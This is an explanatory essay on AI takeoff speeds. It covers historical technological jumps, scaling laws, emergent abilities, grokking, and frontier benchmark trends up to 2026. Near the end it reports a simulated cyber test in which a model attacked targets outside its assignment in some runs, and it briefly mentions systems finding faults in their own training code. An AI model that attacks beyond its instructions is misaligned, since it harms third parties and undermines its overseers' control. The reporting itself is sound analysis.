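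*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, used a less selective sample of 50 technologies, taken from a Wikipedia list not compiled with jumps in mind. Based on brief reading about each one, the post judged that 19 had seen a jump, 12 of them big. It guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which gives 4 out of 50, or 8%. These are one person's quick judgements, but some can be checked. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the 50 technologies, and the post had marked seven of those as plausible big jumps. AI Impacts had confirmed only three.

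The chance of a large jump also depends on the length of the period. The trends in AI Impacts' study averaged about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year each, or 0.03 over thirty years. But some records go back thousands of years, and nine of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1987, so the rate for a modern technology could be higher. Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

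Measuring jumps in years also makes them look small in fields that improve quickly. Nuclear weapons were about eleven doublings ahead of older explosives. If explosives had been doubling in power every year, the same leap would have been only eleven years of progress, far short of "large". One comment on the LessWrong post applies this reasoning to AI, at a time when the biggest projects cost around $100 million. A secret trillion-dollar project would have spent ten thousand times as much, but would have been less than four years ahead of the rapid growth in computing power. It wouldn't qualify even as a moderate jump, even though its lead would be important.

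### How random search can produce a smooth curve

Manufacturers often find that the cost of making an item falls by a constant percentage each time the total number made doubles. A typical figure is 20%, so the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. Trial and error can produce this curve, even though it looks like the result of steady learning. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explained the curve by random search among a fixed population of possible techniques.

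*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) works through the simplest case, in which a new design is equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, a random design is cheaper with probability c, and the cheaper designs cost c/2 on average. Each success therefore halves the cost on average, and the next success takes about twice as long to find. After t tries the average cost is 1/(1 + t), so doubling a large number of tries roughly halves the cost. This is the uniform case of drawing slips from a hat, except that the lowest number wins.

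The cost falls along a smooth curve, like t^(−1/γ), only if the chance that a random design costs less than c is proportional to c^γ when c is small. A larger γ means cheap designs are rarer. There also have to be cheaper designs left to find. In Muth's theory, cost reductions are irregular and eventually stop.

Most products have many parts, and changing one often affects others. McNerney and colleagues modelled a design in which each part affects d parts, counting itself. Each try picks a part at random, draws new costs for all the parts it affects and keeps them if their total is lower. After t tries, cost falls like t^(−1/(γd)). With γ = 1 and d = 3, it falls by about 20% each time the number of tries doubles, which is the typical figure. The total number of parts doesn't change that long-run rate, but more connections between them slow progress. Once costs have halved, tries that change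 a single part succeed half as often as before, while tries that change three parts succeed only an eighth as often, because all three new costs have to be low at the same time.

If every part has the same number of connections, progress is fairly steady. If one part is much harder to improve than the rest, it eventually accounts for most of the cost. In one of McNerney and colleagues' simulations, the worst part could improve only as part of a group of four, while the next worst could improve in a group of two. The total cost stayed almost unchanged for long periods and then dropped sharply whenever the search found a better version of the worst part. The same kind of random search can therefore produce a smooth trend or a series of jumps, depending on the design. (The model counts tries, so it matches factory data only if each item made leads to about the same number of tries.)

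Economists have used similar models for whole economies. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Samuel Kortum tried to explain why the number of American researchers had grown rapidly for three decades while their annual patents stayed roughly constant and productivity grew no faster. In his model, researchers draw techniques at random. If they patent only techniques that beat all earlier ones, the number of patents grows like the logarithm of the number of draws. So if the total number of draws keeps doubling at regular intervals, each interval produces the same number of new patents. For productivity to grow at a steady rate as well, each patented technique has to improve on the last by about the same percentage on average. That requires the quality of techniques to follow a Pareto distribution, or another with the same kind of tail.

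The economist Charles Jones showed in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that steady growth doesn't need such a heavy tail if ideas are combinations of ingredients. Ten ingredients make 1,024 combinations, and twenty make about a million. If the values of the combinations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best of them averages 7.5 with ten ingredients and 14.4 with twenty. Doubling the ingredients almost doubles the best result, so if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, productivity grows by roughly 2% a year too. This assumes that people can find the best combination, even though each new ingredient doubles the number of combinations to consider.

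These models show that smooth progress doesn't require careful planning or a steady supply of insights. But they describe averages over many searches, and they assume that search effort grows smoothly. Muth's model also keeps the population of possibilities fixed, whereas the discovery of nuclear fission gave engineers a new population of explosives to search, with far more energy available per kilogram than the old one. The models don't predict how often such discoveries will happen.

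### The argument from competition

Christiano expects gradual progress mainly because, if someone can build an impressive machine today, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier. A slightly worse machine is usually still worth having, so people build it. The first really powerful AI would then replace a system that was almost as powerful.

One objection is that a small technical improvement can have an enormous effect if it crosses a threshold. A slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that people put more effort into reaching valuable thresholds. Suppose current guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and a gun is a hundred times as useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 metres a second instead of just under. Because buyers would pay up to a hundred times as much for the faster gun, manufacturers can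 afford to develop it while it still costs nearly a hundred times as much to make. When it arrives, bullet speed jumps, but value for money hardly changes.

AI Impacts says it doesn't know how well the evidence supports this argument. The early cost of nuclear weapons fits it, and so does the larger number of jumps in product features. But the argument works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is and can reach it by spending more. Physicists in 1930 didn't know they could build a nuclear bomb, so demand for bigger explosions couldn't have led them to build a slightly worse bomb first.

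The transatlantic records also raise a difficulty for an earlier argument by AI Impacts. The group considered whether a machine that finally matches people at every skill a job needs will already be far better at some of them. A self-driving car safe enough for public roads might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, for instance. The group replied that new processes replace old ones all the time and large jumps are rare, so this can't cause large jumps often. It added that people can use machines for part of a job, as drivers already do for navigation. But at the time it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. The later study found that the first transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile were jumps of this kind. Planes couldn't carry passengers across the ocean until they had enough range, and by then they were much faster than ships.

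A new technology might also "start high", with no weaker version before it. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and inventors didn't have to start with one the width of an atom. AI Impacts argues that this rarely matters, because an important new ability would also show up in some broader measure that people had already been improving. If AI suddenly gained an ability that could transform the economy, for example, people should also suddenly get much better at turning resources into profit. That would make the jump easier to detect, but it doesn't show that the jump is unlikely.

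Robin Hanson compares AI to the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes that revolution as the work of many people who made improvements over decades, with no single moment when a country industrialised. If progress is the sum of many small gains, no one team's discovery should put it far ahead of everyone else. AI Impacts' data mostly fit this argument. On average, about 14% of the progress in a trend came from large, robust jumps. This figure excludes moderate and doubtful jumps, but AI Impacts also chose trends where it expected jumps, so the share in ordinary trends may well be lower.

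### Smooth measures, first versions and simple insights

Yudkowsky replies that progress often looks smooth only because people choose the measure afterwards. The post on his debate with Christiano gives the example of an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In one year it goes from 5 to 15, and a minor journal publishes a paper about it. A few years later it goes from 66 to 200 and transforms society. The growth rate never changed, but nobody could have used it to predict the transformation without knowing how IQ would affect the world.

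A comment on the LessWrong post about the fifty technologies suggests asking instead whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships may have improved gradually over centuries, but they did not arrive gradually for the Aztecs. Christiano accepts that other measures may matter more, but he wants Yudkowsky to name one. He is willing to predict gradual change in the number of jobs AI does, or in how much people pay for it. (In 2021 the two men began trying to settle the dispute by making forecasts.)

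This is a good reason to choose a measure before looking at the data, but it doesn't make every smooth trend meaningless. AI Impacts started with measures that seemed natural and looked for jumps in them, and still found none of ten years or more in 18 of the 38 trends. Neither of its two AI examples, chess and image recognition, showed a jump of that size. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in image recognition in 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend covered only two years.

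Yudkowsky also argues that the first working version of a technology is different from later improvements. The Wright brothers built the first powered plane that could fly properly, not a plane with four times the wingspan of an earlier one. Today's airliners improve only slightly from year to year. If human-level AI depends on an invention that nobody has made yet, the early history of flight may be a better guide than the recent history of airliners, but the reverse is true if developers can reach it by improving existing systems.

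The first version of a technology is often bad. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month. It was far faster than a ship for short messages, but slower for anything over about 1,400 words. The Wright brothers' first flights covered only a few hundred feet, and the first non-stop Atlantic crossing came sixteen years later. First versions can therefore give people some warning, even when a later one breaks a record by a wide margin.

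A last argument for a jump is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm. The reasons AI Impacts lists for thinking so include that human intelligence seems to have evolved fairly quickly, and that the kinds of thinking needed to play Go may be enough for many other intellectual tasks. If researchers haven't found the algorithm yet, finding it could cause a jump, though simple inventions have rarely done so. If the algorithm is deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, the remaining work is mostly adjusting it and adding computing power. We would usually expect that work to bring continuous progress, unless a small increase in computing power can suddenly produce a new skill.

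## Neural network training and skills that appear suddenly

As a neural network trains, its average error falls smoothly, but it can learn a particular skill suddenly. Both patterns follow from how training searches for better networks.

### Gradient descent as a local search

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Each setting of the weights is a candidate, and the scorer is the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs match the training examples. For a language model, the loss on each token, or piece of text, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9.

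Natural selection has to wait for a useful mutation. Training instead uses gradient descent, which calculates what small change to each weight would lower the loss and then changes all the weights slightly at once. Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is (w − 2)². At w = 5 the loss is 9 and its slope is 6. If each step subtracts a tenth of the slope from w, the first step moves w to 4.4 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step moves w to 3.92 and the loss falls to 3.69. The procedure is the same with a billion weights, and computing all billion slopes takes only about twice as much work as computing the loss.

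Gradient descent fits the definition of search loosely, because it proposes one candidate at a time and normally keeps it without checking that it is better. Some steps make the loss worse, because developers usually estimate the slopes from a small batch of examples. The search is local and doesn't look ahead, much like natural selection. It also slows down wherever the loss is nearly flat, because the steps get smaller as the slopes do.

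### How the error falls

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) described how the loss falls as developers add weights, training data or computing power. If the other two aren't holding the model back, the loss follows a power law in each. For the number of weights, N, the law is

L = (N_c / N)^α

where N_c is a constant. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, quote 0.076 as the early estimate of α. They measured 0.083 on six models of the Pythia family, though a seventh and larger one didn't fit the trend. With an exponent of 0.076, ten times as many weights reduce the loss by 16%, and halving it takes about 9,000 times as many.

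*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) summarises two ways researchers have since revised the advice that developers drew from these laws. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of computing a larger model has to train on less text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues calculated the best balance between model size and amount of text, and found that existing models were too large for the text they had trained on. Their model Chinchilla performed better than the earlier Gopher, despite having a quarter as many weights and using similar computing power. In 2023 other researchers extended the law to models trained on the same text several times, which helps less than training on new text.

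Like Elo, loss is only one scale. A 16% reduction doesn't tell us which new things a model can do.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. GPT-3 models could do almost no three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion weights, and LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 was still at chance with 175 billion weights. Its developers suggested that its design might be the cause, but PaLM, which has the same basic design, later scored above chance with 540 billion weights.

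If abilities appear suddenly, nobody can predict them by extending the results of smaller models. But the evidence has wide gaps between model sizes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports a significant jump in arithmetic between GPT-3's two largest versions, the larger of which had 13 times as many weights. A smooth rise would also look like a jump if nobody trained a model in between.

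### The fifty-step task

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the sudden jump in a model's score. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the answer counts only if every step is right. The chance of success is then p^50.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all 50 right |
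|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.97 | 1.5 | 21.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore raises the rate of full success from 0.5% to about 60%. A small test makes the change look even more abrupt, because a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on 100 problems.

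Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for exact answers, performance appeared to jump. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, it improved smoothly. With more test problems, even the small models scored above chance on exact answers. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Finally, they deliberately produced a jump in an image classifier's performance by giving it credit only when it labelled several images in a row correctly.

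The steps aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3 got 25–26% of four-digit sums right and 9–10% of five-digit ones. If every digit were equally hard, one more digit would have lowered the success rate only to about 18 or 19%.

Whether the jump matters depends on what the user can do with a partly correct result. Someone who can spot and fix mistakes will have an average of five to fix at a per-digit accuracy of 0.90 and one in every two results at 0.99, so their work shrinks steadily. Someone who needs a payment to reach the right account gains nothing from a number with one wrong digit. For that person, raising the chance of a fully correct number from 0.5% to 60% turns a useless system into an often useful one. Repeated sampling with a reliable checker can make the jump less sharp, since 200 attempts at 0.5% each give a 64% chance of at least one success.

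Such a change is also easier to predict than the word "emergent" suggests. If the error rate on each step starts at 10% and halves every year, the rate of full success rises from 0.5% to 7.7%, 28%, 53% and 73% over four years. The rise is fast but continuous, and anyone who measured the error rate on individual steps could have predicted it.

The scoring rule doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether it might, and noted that jumps also appear on tasks where the model only has to choose a category. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice questions disappeared when they used the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probability of each option. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used the same score on two large multiple-choice exams, and performance still began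 to rise only after the model's overall loss had fallen below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that better scoring smooths out some jumps but not others.

### Grokking

A network can also start to do well on new examples long after it has mastered the training examples. Researchers call this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The task was clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Their clock had 113 hours, which gives 12,769 possible sums, and they trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

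Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network did the sums. It treated each number as a rotation around a circle, combined the two rotations using trigonometry and read off where they ended. It did this at five different speeds, so that only the correct answer fitted all five. When the researchers removed the components at those five speeds, performance fell to chance, while removing all the other components, 95% of the total, improved it slightly.

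This gave them two measurements to follow during training: how well the network did using only the five components, and how well it did without those components. Both changed gradually before the sudden rise. The network first memorised the training sums, then slowly built the rotation method alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, eventually removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only during this removal, after the network had learned the method. Without weight decay or something similar, grokking did not occur.

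*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes an explanation by Varma and colleagues in which memorising competes with the general method. Memorising needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the general method does not, so weight decay favours the general method when there are enough examples. Varma and colleagues correctly predicted from this that a network could "ungrok", or go back to memorising, if it continued training on far fewer examples.

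Hidden progress can also happen without memorisation. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) used each training example only once, so the network performed poorly on old and new examples alike until it suddenly mastered the task. Useful internal features had been forming before that. Researchers usually find measures of this hidden progress by studying the finished network afterwards, which gives no warning during training.

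### Many small jumps in a smooth total

Michaud and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile sudden skills with smooth scaling laws. They suppose that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, which they call quanta. A network either has a given skill or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. If the kth skill is needed with frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then after the network has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to n^(−α). If each skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the total number of weights, N, so the removable loss follows a power law, N^(−α).

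Each new skill lowers the loss, but the drops soon become tiny. With α = 0.4, the thousandth skill comes up about 1/16,000 as often as the first.

To test the idea, they built 500 puzzles. In each one, the network received a string of 100 bits and had to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions was odd or even. The puzzles' frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4, so some came up much more often than others. On any one puzzle, the loss stayed level and then dropped suddenly. The average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, roughly as the theory predicted. Averaging over problems had a similar effect in repeated sampling.

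The evidence from real language is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens fell at one particular size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions use several skills at once, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to refute. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the exponent for network size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

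The power law may also have other sources. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that one popular explanation is power laws in the data, such as Zipf's law. Under Zipf's law, the nth most common word appears about 1/n times as often as the most common one. But *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites experiments with random walks on graphs in which the loss followed a power law even though the data had no obvious one.

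Researchers still use the idea of separate skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a law for developers who are running short of new text. Repeating text adds no new examples of rare skills, so model size and the amount of unique text both limit how many skills a model can learn, and extra weights help less when text is scarce.

If this account is roughly right, a smooth loss curve is weak evidence against jumps in the skills people care about. The loss weights each skill by how often it helps to predict text. A skill needed for one token in a million would hardly change the loss, but it might let a system find faults in its own training code.

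### Training the same model again

Developers usually train only one model at each large size, because each run is expensive. This can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose the chance of learning some skill in a training run is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. If developers train one of each, the small and medium models might well fail and the large one succeed, and the skill would seem to need a large model.

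In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition, using 200 random seeds at each size. A seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. Depending on the seed, performance could rise smoothly with size or jump suddenly. The share of successful runs rose gradually. But there was also a real threshold at three layers, where the successful group appeared abruptly. No network with fewer layers succeeded.

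Zhao and colleagues didn't have the resources to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5 models, randomised the last part of each one and trained it further, 80 times per setting. When 10% of the extra training data came from a multiple-choice exam, the models with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups. One group scored near zero, below random guessing, because it didn't answer in the required format. The other scored 25% or more. All the models with 1.5 billion weights did about as well as guessing or better. The split remained when the researchers measured the loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy, so scoring by accuracy can't have created it. The test is indirect, because the models had learned most of what they knew before the experiment began.

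In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied full training runs of Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct answer typically rose sharply between two saved versions only 1,000 steps apart, in runs of 143,000 steps.

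The jump seems to come from attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 components from the version just after the jump into the version just before it, and this alone recovered most of the gain. The repetition task needs at least two patterns, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies what followed the current token last time. Either one alone is of little use, so the skill appears when both are in place. They tested each skill on a single prompt, though they report that larger tests gave similar results.

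### Forecasting a jump

If one of the necessary parts forms early, it can serve as a warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds and recorded when each learned to continue repeated sequences. All of them learned this between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The attention pattern linking each token to the previous one formed about 975 steps earlier, and the order in which the networks formed it almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned the skill (rank correlation 0.977). The training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the jump was already under way.

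Howe then applied the forecasting rule to new networks without changing it. The skill appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all 10 networks with a different width and less repetition in the training data, and in 9 of 10 networks trained on a different artificial language.

The rule gave false alarms when the previous-token pattern was useful for something else. Howe designed a language with this property and trained ten networks on it. None could learn to continue repeated sequences, but the warning went off in all ten. Combining the warning with an early sign of the skill in the network's behaviour removed the false alarms. The 975-step gap more than doubled at half the learning rate, so a fraction of the steps to the jump describes the warning's timing better than a fixed number of steps. Across 80 runs, the warning came about 84% of the way to the jump.

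These networks were tiny, and researchers had already identified the parts of the skill. Nobody has done that for research ability or deception. Snell and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that training a model directly on a task can bring out an ability at a smaller size than usual. Developers could therefore train a small model on a skill to check whether larger models are close to acquiring it, a cruder method that requires less knowledge of the skill.

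### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

Skills can also appear suddenly when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B's performance plateaued for a long time and then rose suddenly, both when it learned to write programs for a puzzle game and when it learned to write simulations of bouncing balls. Nemotron-14B, a model from a different family, showed the same pattern on another set of puzzles. Qwen3-4B's performance on the puzzle game later collapsed when training continued.

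We should expect a plateau when success is rare. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each problem and learns only from those that succeed. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, fewer than 2% of the problems give it anything to learn from. If one in ten succeeds, about 81% of the problems do. Each improvement therefore gives the model more useful examples, and progress speeds up until few failures remain.

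But these experiments measured how often a program passed every test. An all-or-nothing score like this can make steady progress look like a jump, so part of the suddenness may come from the scoring.

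## Frontier AI models from 2023 to 2026

Small networks can learn a skill suddenly, but a takeoff would depend on how the best available models improve. Several groups have measured these frontier models since 2023, so we can look for jumps in their performance, much as AI Impacts did for ships and explosives.

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A single benchmark can't show a long trend because, Epoch AI finds, the leading models tend to score near the maximum within one to three years, and the test then no longer distinguishes between them. The index estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI fixes the scale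 by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. On this scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra lists that model at 167 in September 2026.

### A step or a steeper slope

After a change of slope, the gap from the old trend starts at zero and grows every month, whereas a jump opens a gap at once. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024 and may have brought both a jump and a change of slope. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

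Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports models' scores on a capabilities index. The index rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 to 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 3.3 points a year. Twelve weeks later, o1-preview scored 135.2. At the earlier rate, that 5.2-point gain would have taken 19 months instead of less than three, so the jump put o1-preview about 16 months ahead of the earlier trend.

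That answer depends heavily on where the earlier trend starts.

| Start of the earlier trend | Index at the start | Points a year up to June 2024 | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM, December 2021 | 109.0 | 8.3 | 5 months |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 118.6 | 5.0 | 10 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.3 | 16 months |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 126.6 | 11.2 | 3 months |

Starting from GPT-4 gives the largest jump because GPT-4 was well ahead of earlier models and the index then barely moved for a year. The first two rows are the least reliable because estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*.

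The date assigned to a single model can affect the result as much as the choice of window. The same table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024, and counting that model would cut the 16-month jump to about three months. A later edition from Epoch AI lists the May version at only 127.2 and a version released in September, twelve days after o1-preview, at 132.7. The 90% interval for o1-preview's score in the older table runs from 129.7 to 139.7, so the true step could have been close to zero.

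Fitting lines through many models is safer than comparing two or three. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. When o1-preview came out, the two lines were about 4.7 points apart. That is roughly nine months of progress at the old rate, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. By June 2026, the steeper slope had added another 13 or 14 points to the gap, so the change in slope has mattered much more than the initial step.

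It's also unclear whether there was a sharp break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and repeatedly tested how well each curve predicted later results from earlier ones. On three of the measures, two separate lines predicted best, with reasoning models showing a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. But on each measure, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, with progress 90% faster afterwards. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a search for a single break assumes.

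The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. But the three measures that did show acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers have trained their models hardest. Progress may not have accelerated as much elsewhere.

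*General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. But extending the trend has predicted later scores fairly well. Epoch AI's trend line, extended from June 2026, gives a score of 165.3 for early September, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which is within that interval and about six weeks ahead of the line.

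### Floors, ceilings and harnesses

A test can show a jump when ability rises steadily. In the mathematics index that Epoch AI built, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model five units below the question's difficulty succeeds 0.7% of the time and a model four units below succeeds 1.8% of the time. A model that matches the difficulty succeeds 50% of the time, and one more unit takes it to 73%. The same improvement therefore adds one percentage point near the floor and 23 in the middle. This happens even without the all-or-nothing scoring that makes long tasks look sudden.

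ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50% for the frontier models available at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September. If we treat each score as a chance of success, the odds rose from about 0.005 to 0.43 in four months and then to 1.68 in six weeks, roughly tripling every month in both periods. Three scores are too few to establish a law, but a jump in ability isn't needed to explain them.

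On the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for the same model. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember of earlier moves. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for models from all companies, and the 99.9% from one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the 33-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and Astra. Anyone who compared July's 30% with September's 99.9% would count better software around the model as progress in the model itself, though the combination matters more to a user who has both.

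The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's collection of advanced mathematics problems, rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, according to a September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The first score, from July 2025, was on the original 50 problems, and the second, by GPT-6 Astra, was on a corrected set of 43. Epoch then declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch's June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and a correct solution can be marked wrong if the answer key has an error. Two scores also aren't enough to tell whether the rise was steady.

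METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon, which is less prone to these effects. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, nearly six doublings in 29 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

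Here too, the trend became steeper. Epoch AI finds that the time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024 onward. METR's January table gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. However, METR corrected its method in March, which cut some recent values by up to 20%. The UK government's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at an 80% success rate.

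METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks of that length. In May 2026 it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. A model with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 200 could both be reported as "at least 16". The record therefore can't rule out a jump above 16 hours, where one would matter most.

The strongest hints of a jump come from computer security. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that recent models exceeded the earlier trend on its hacking tasks. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on a later test, which ran entirely in simulation with OpenAI's security filters off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, so these rates depend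 on how readily a model exceeds its instructions as well as how well it can hack.

A sharp change also occurred outside the laboratory. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Part of the spike may be a backlog, since the first system that can find a certain kind of flaw can find years' worth of them at once. Even so, the people who had to fix the flaws faced a sudden change that they would not have expected from the steady rise of the capabilities index.

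### How longer thinking helps, and what it costs

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. *Beware of the new scaling paradigm* quotes OpenAI as saying that its models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Unlike independent repeated sampling, a long chain of reasoning lets later steps build on earlier ones. The post also quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said that o1 did better on reasoning tasks the longer it thought. At the time, o1 thought for seconds, and OpenAI was aiming for hours, days and even weeks.

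This gave developers a second way to use computing power. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) says that making models larger had run into difficulties since GPT-4, and that developers had begun using more computing power on each answer instead. The writer Gwern, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, had earlier described progress as a stack of S-shaped curves. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, and the overall trend continues only if somebody finds a new one. Reasoning models fit that description well, so a smooth index doesn't mean that progress would have continued without new methods.

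The gains from longer thinking are roughly logarithmic. For example, if a model solves 50% of a set of problems at $1 per problem, and every tenfold increase in spending adds 10 percentage points, it solves 60% at $10, 70% at $100 and 80% at $1,000. If the cost of a given amount of thinking falls tenfold every year, the 80% result will cost $1 per problem in three years.

In the discussion below the LessWrong post *CoT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), one side argues that a new ability is very expensive at first and only later becomes cheap. They also argue that developers can preview the next model by giving the current one 100 times as much thinking, and so discover some of the next model's dangerous abilities before they finish training it. In Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, matching a program trained with 100 times as much computation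 took about 225 times as much search, so such a preview might be expensive but possible.

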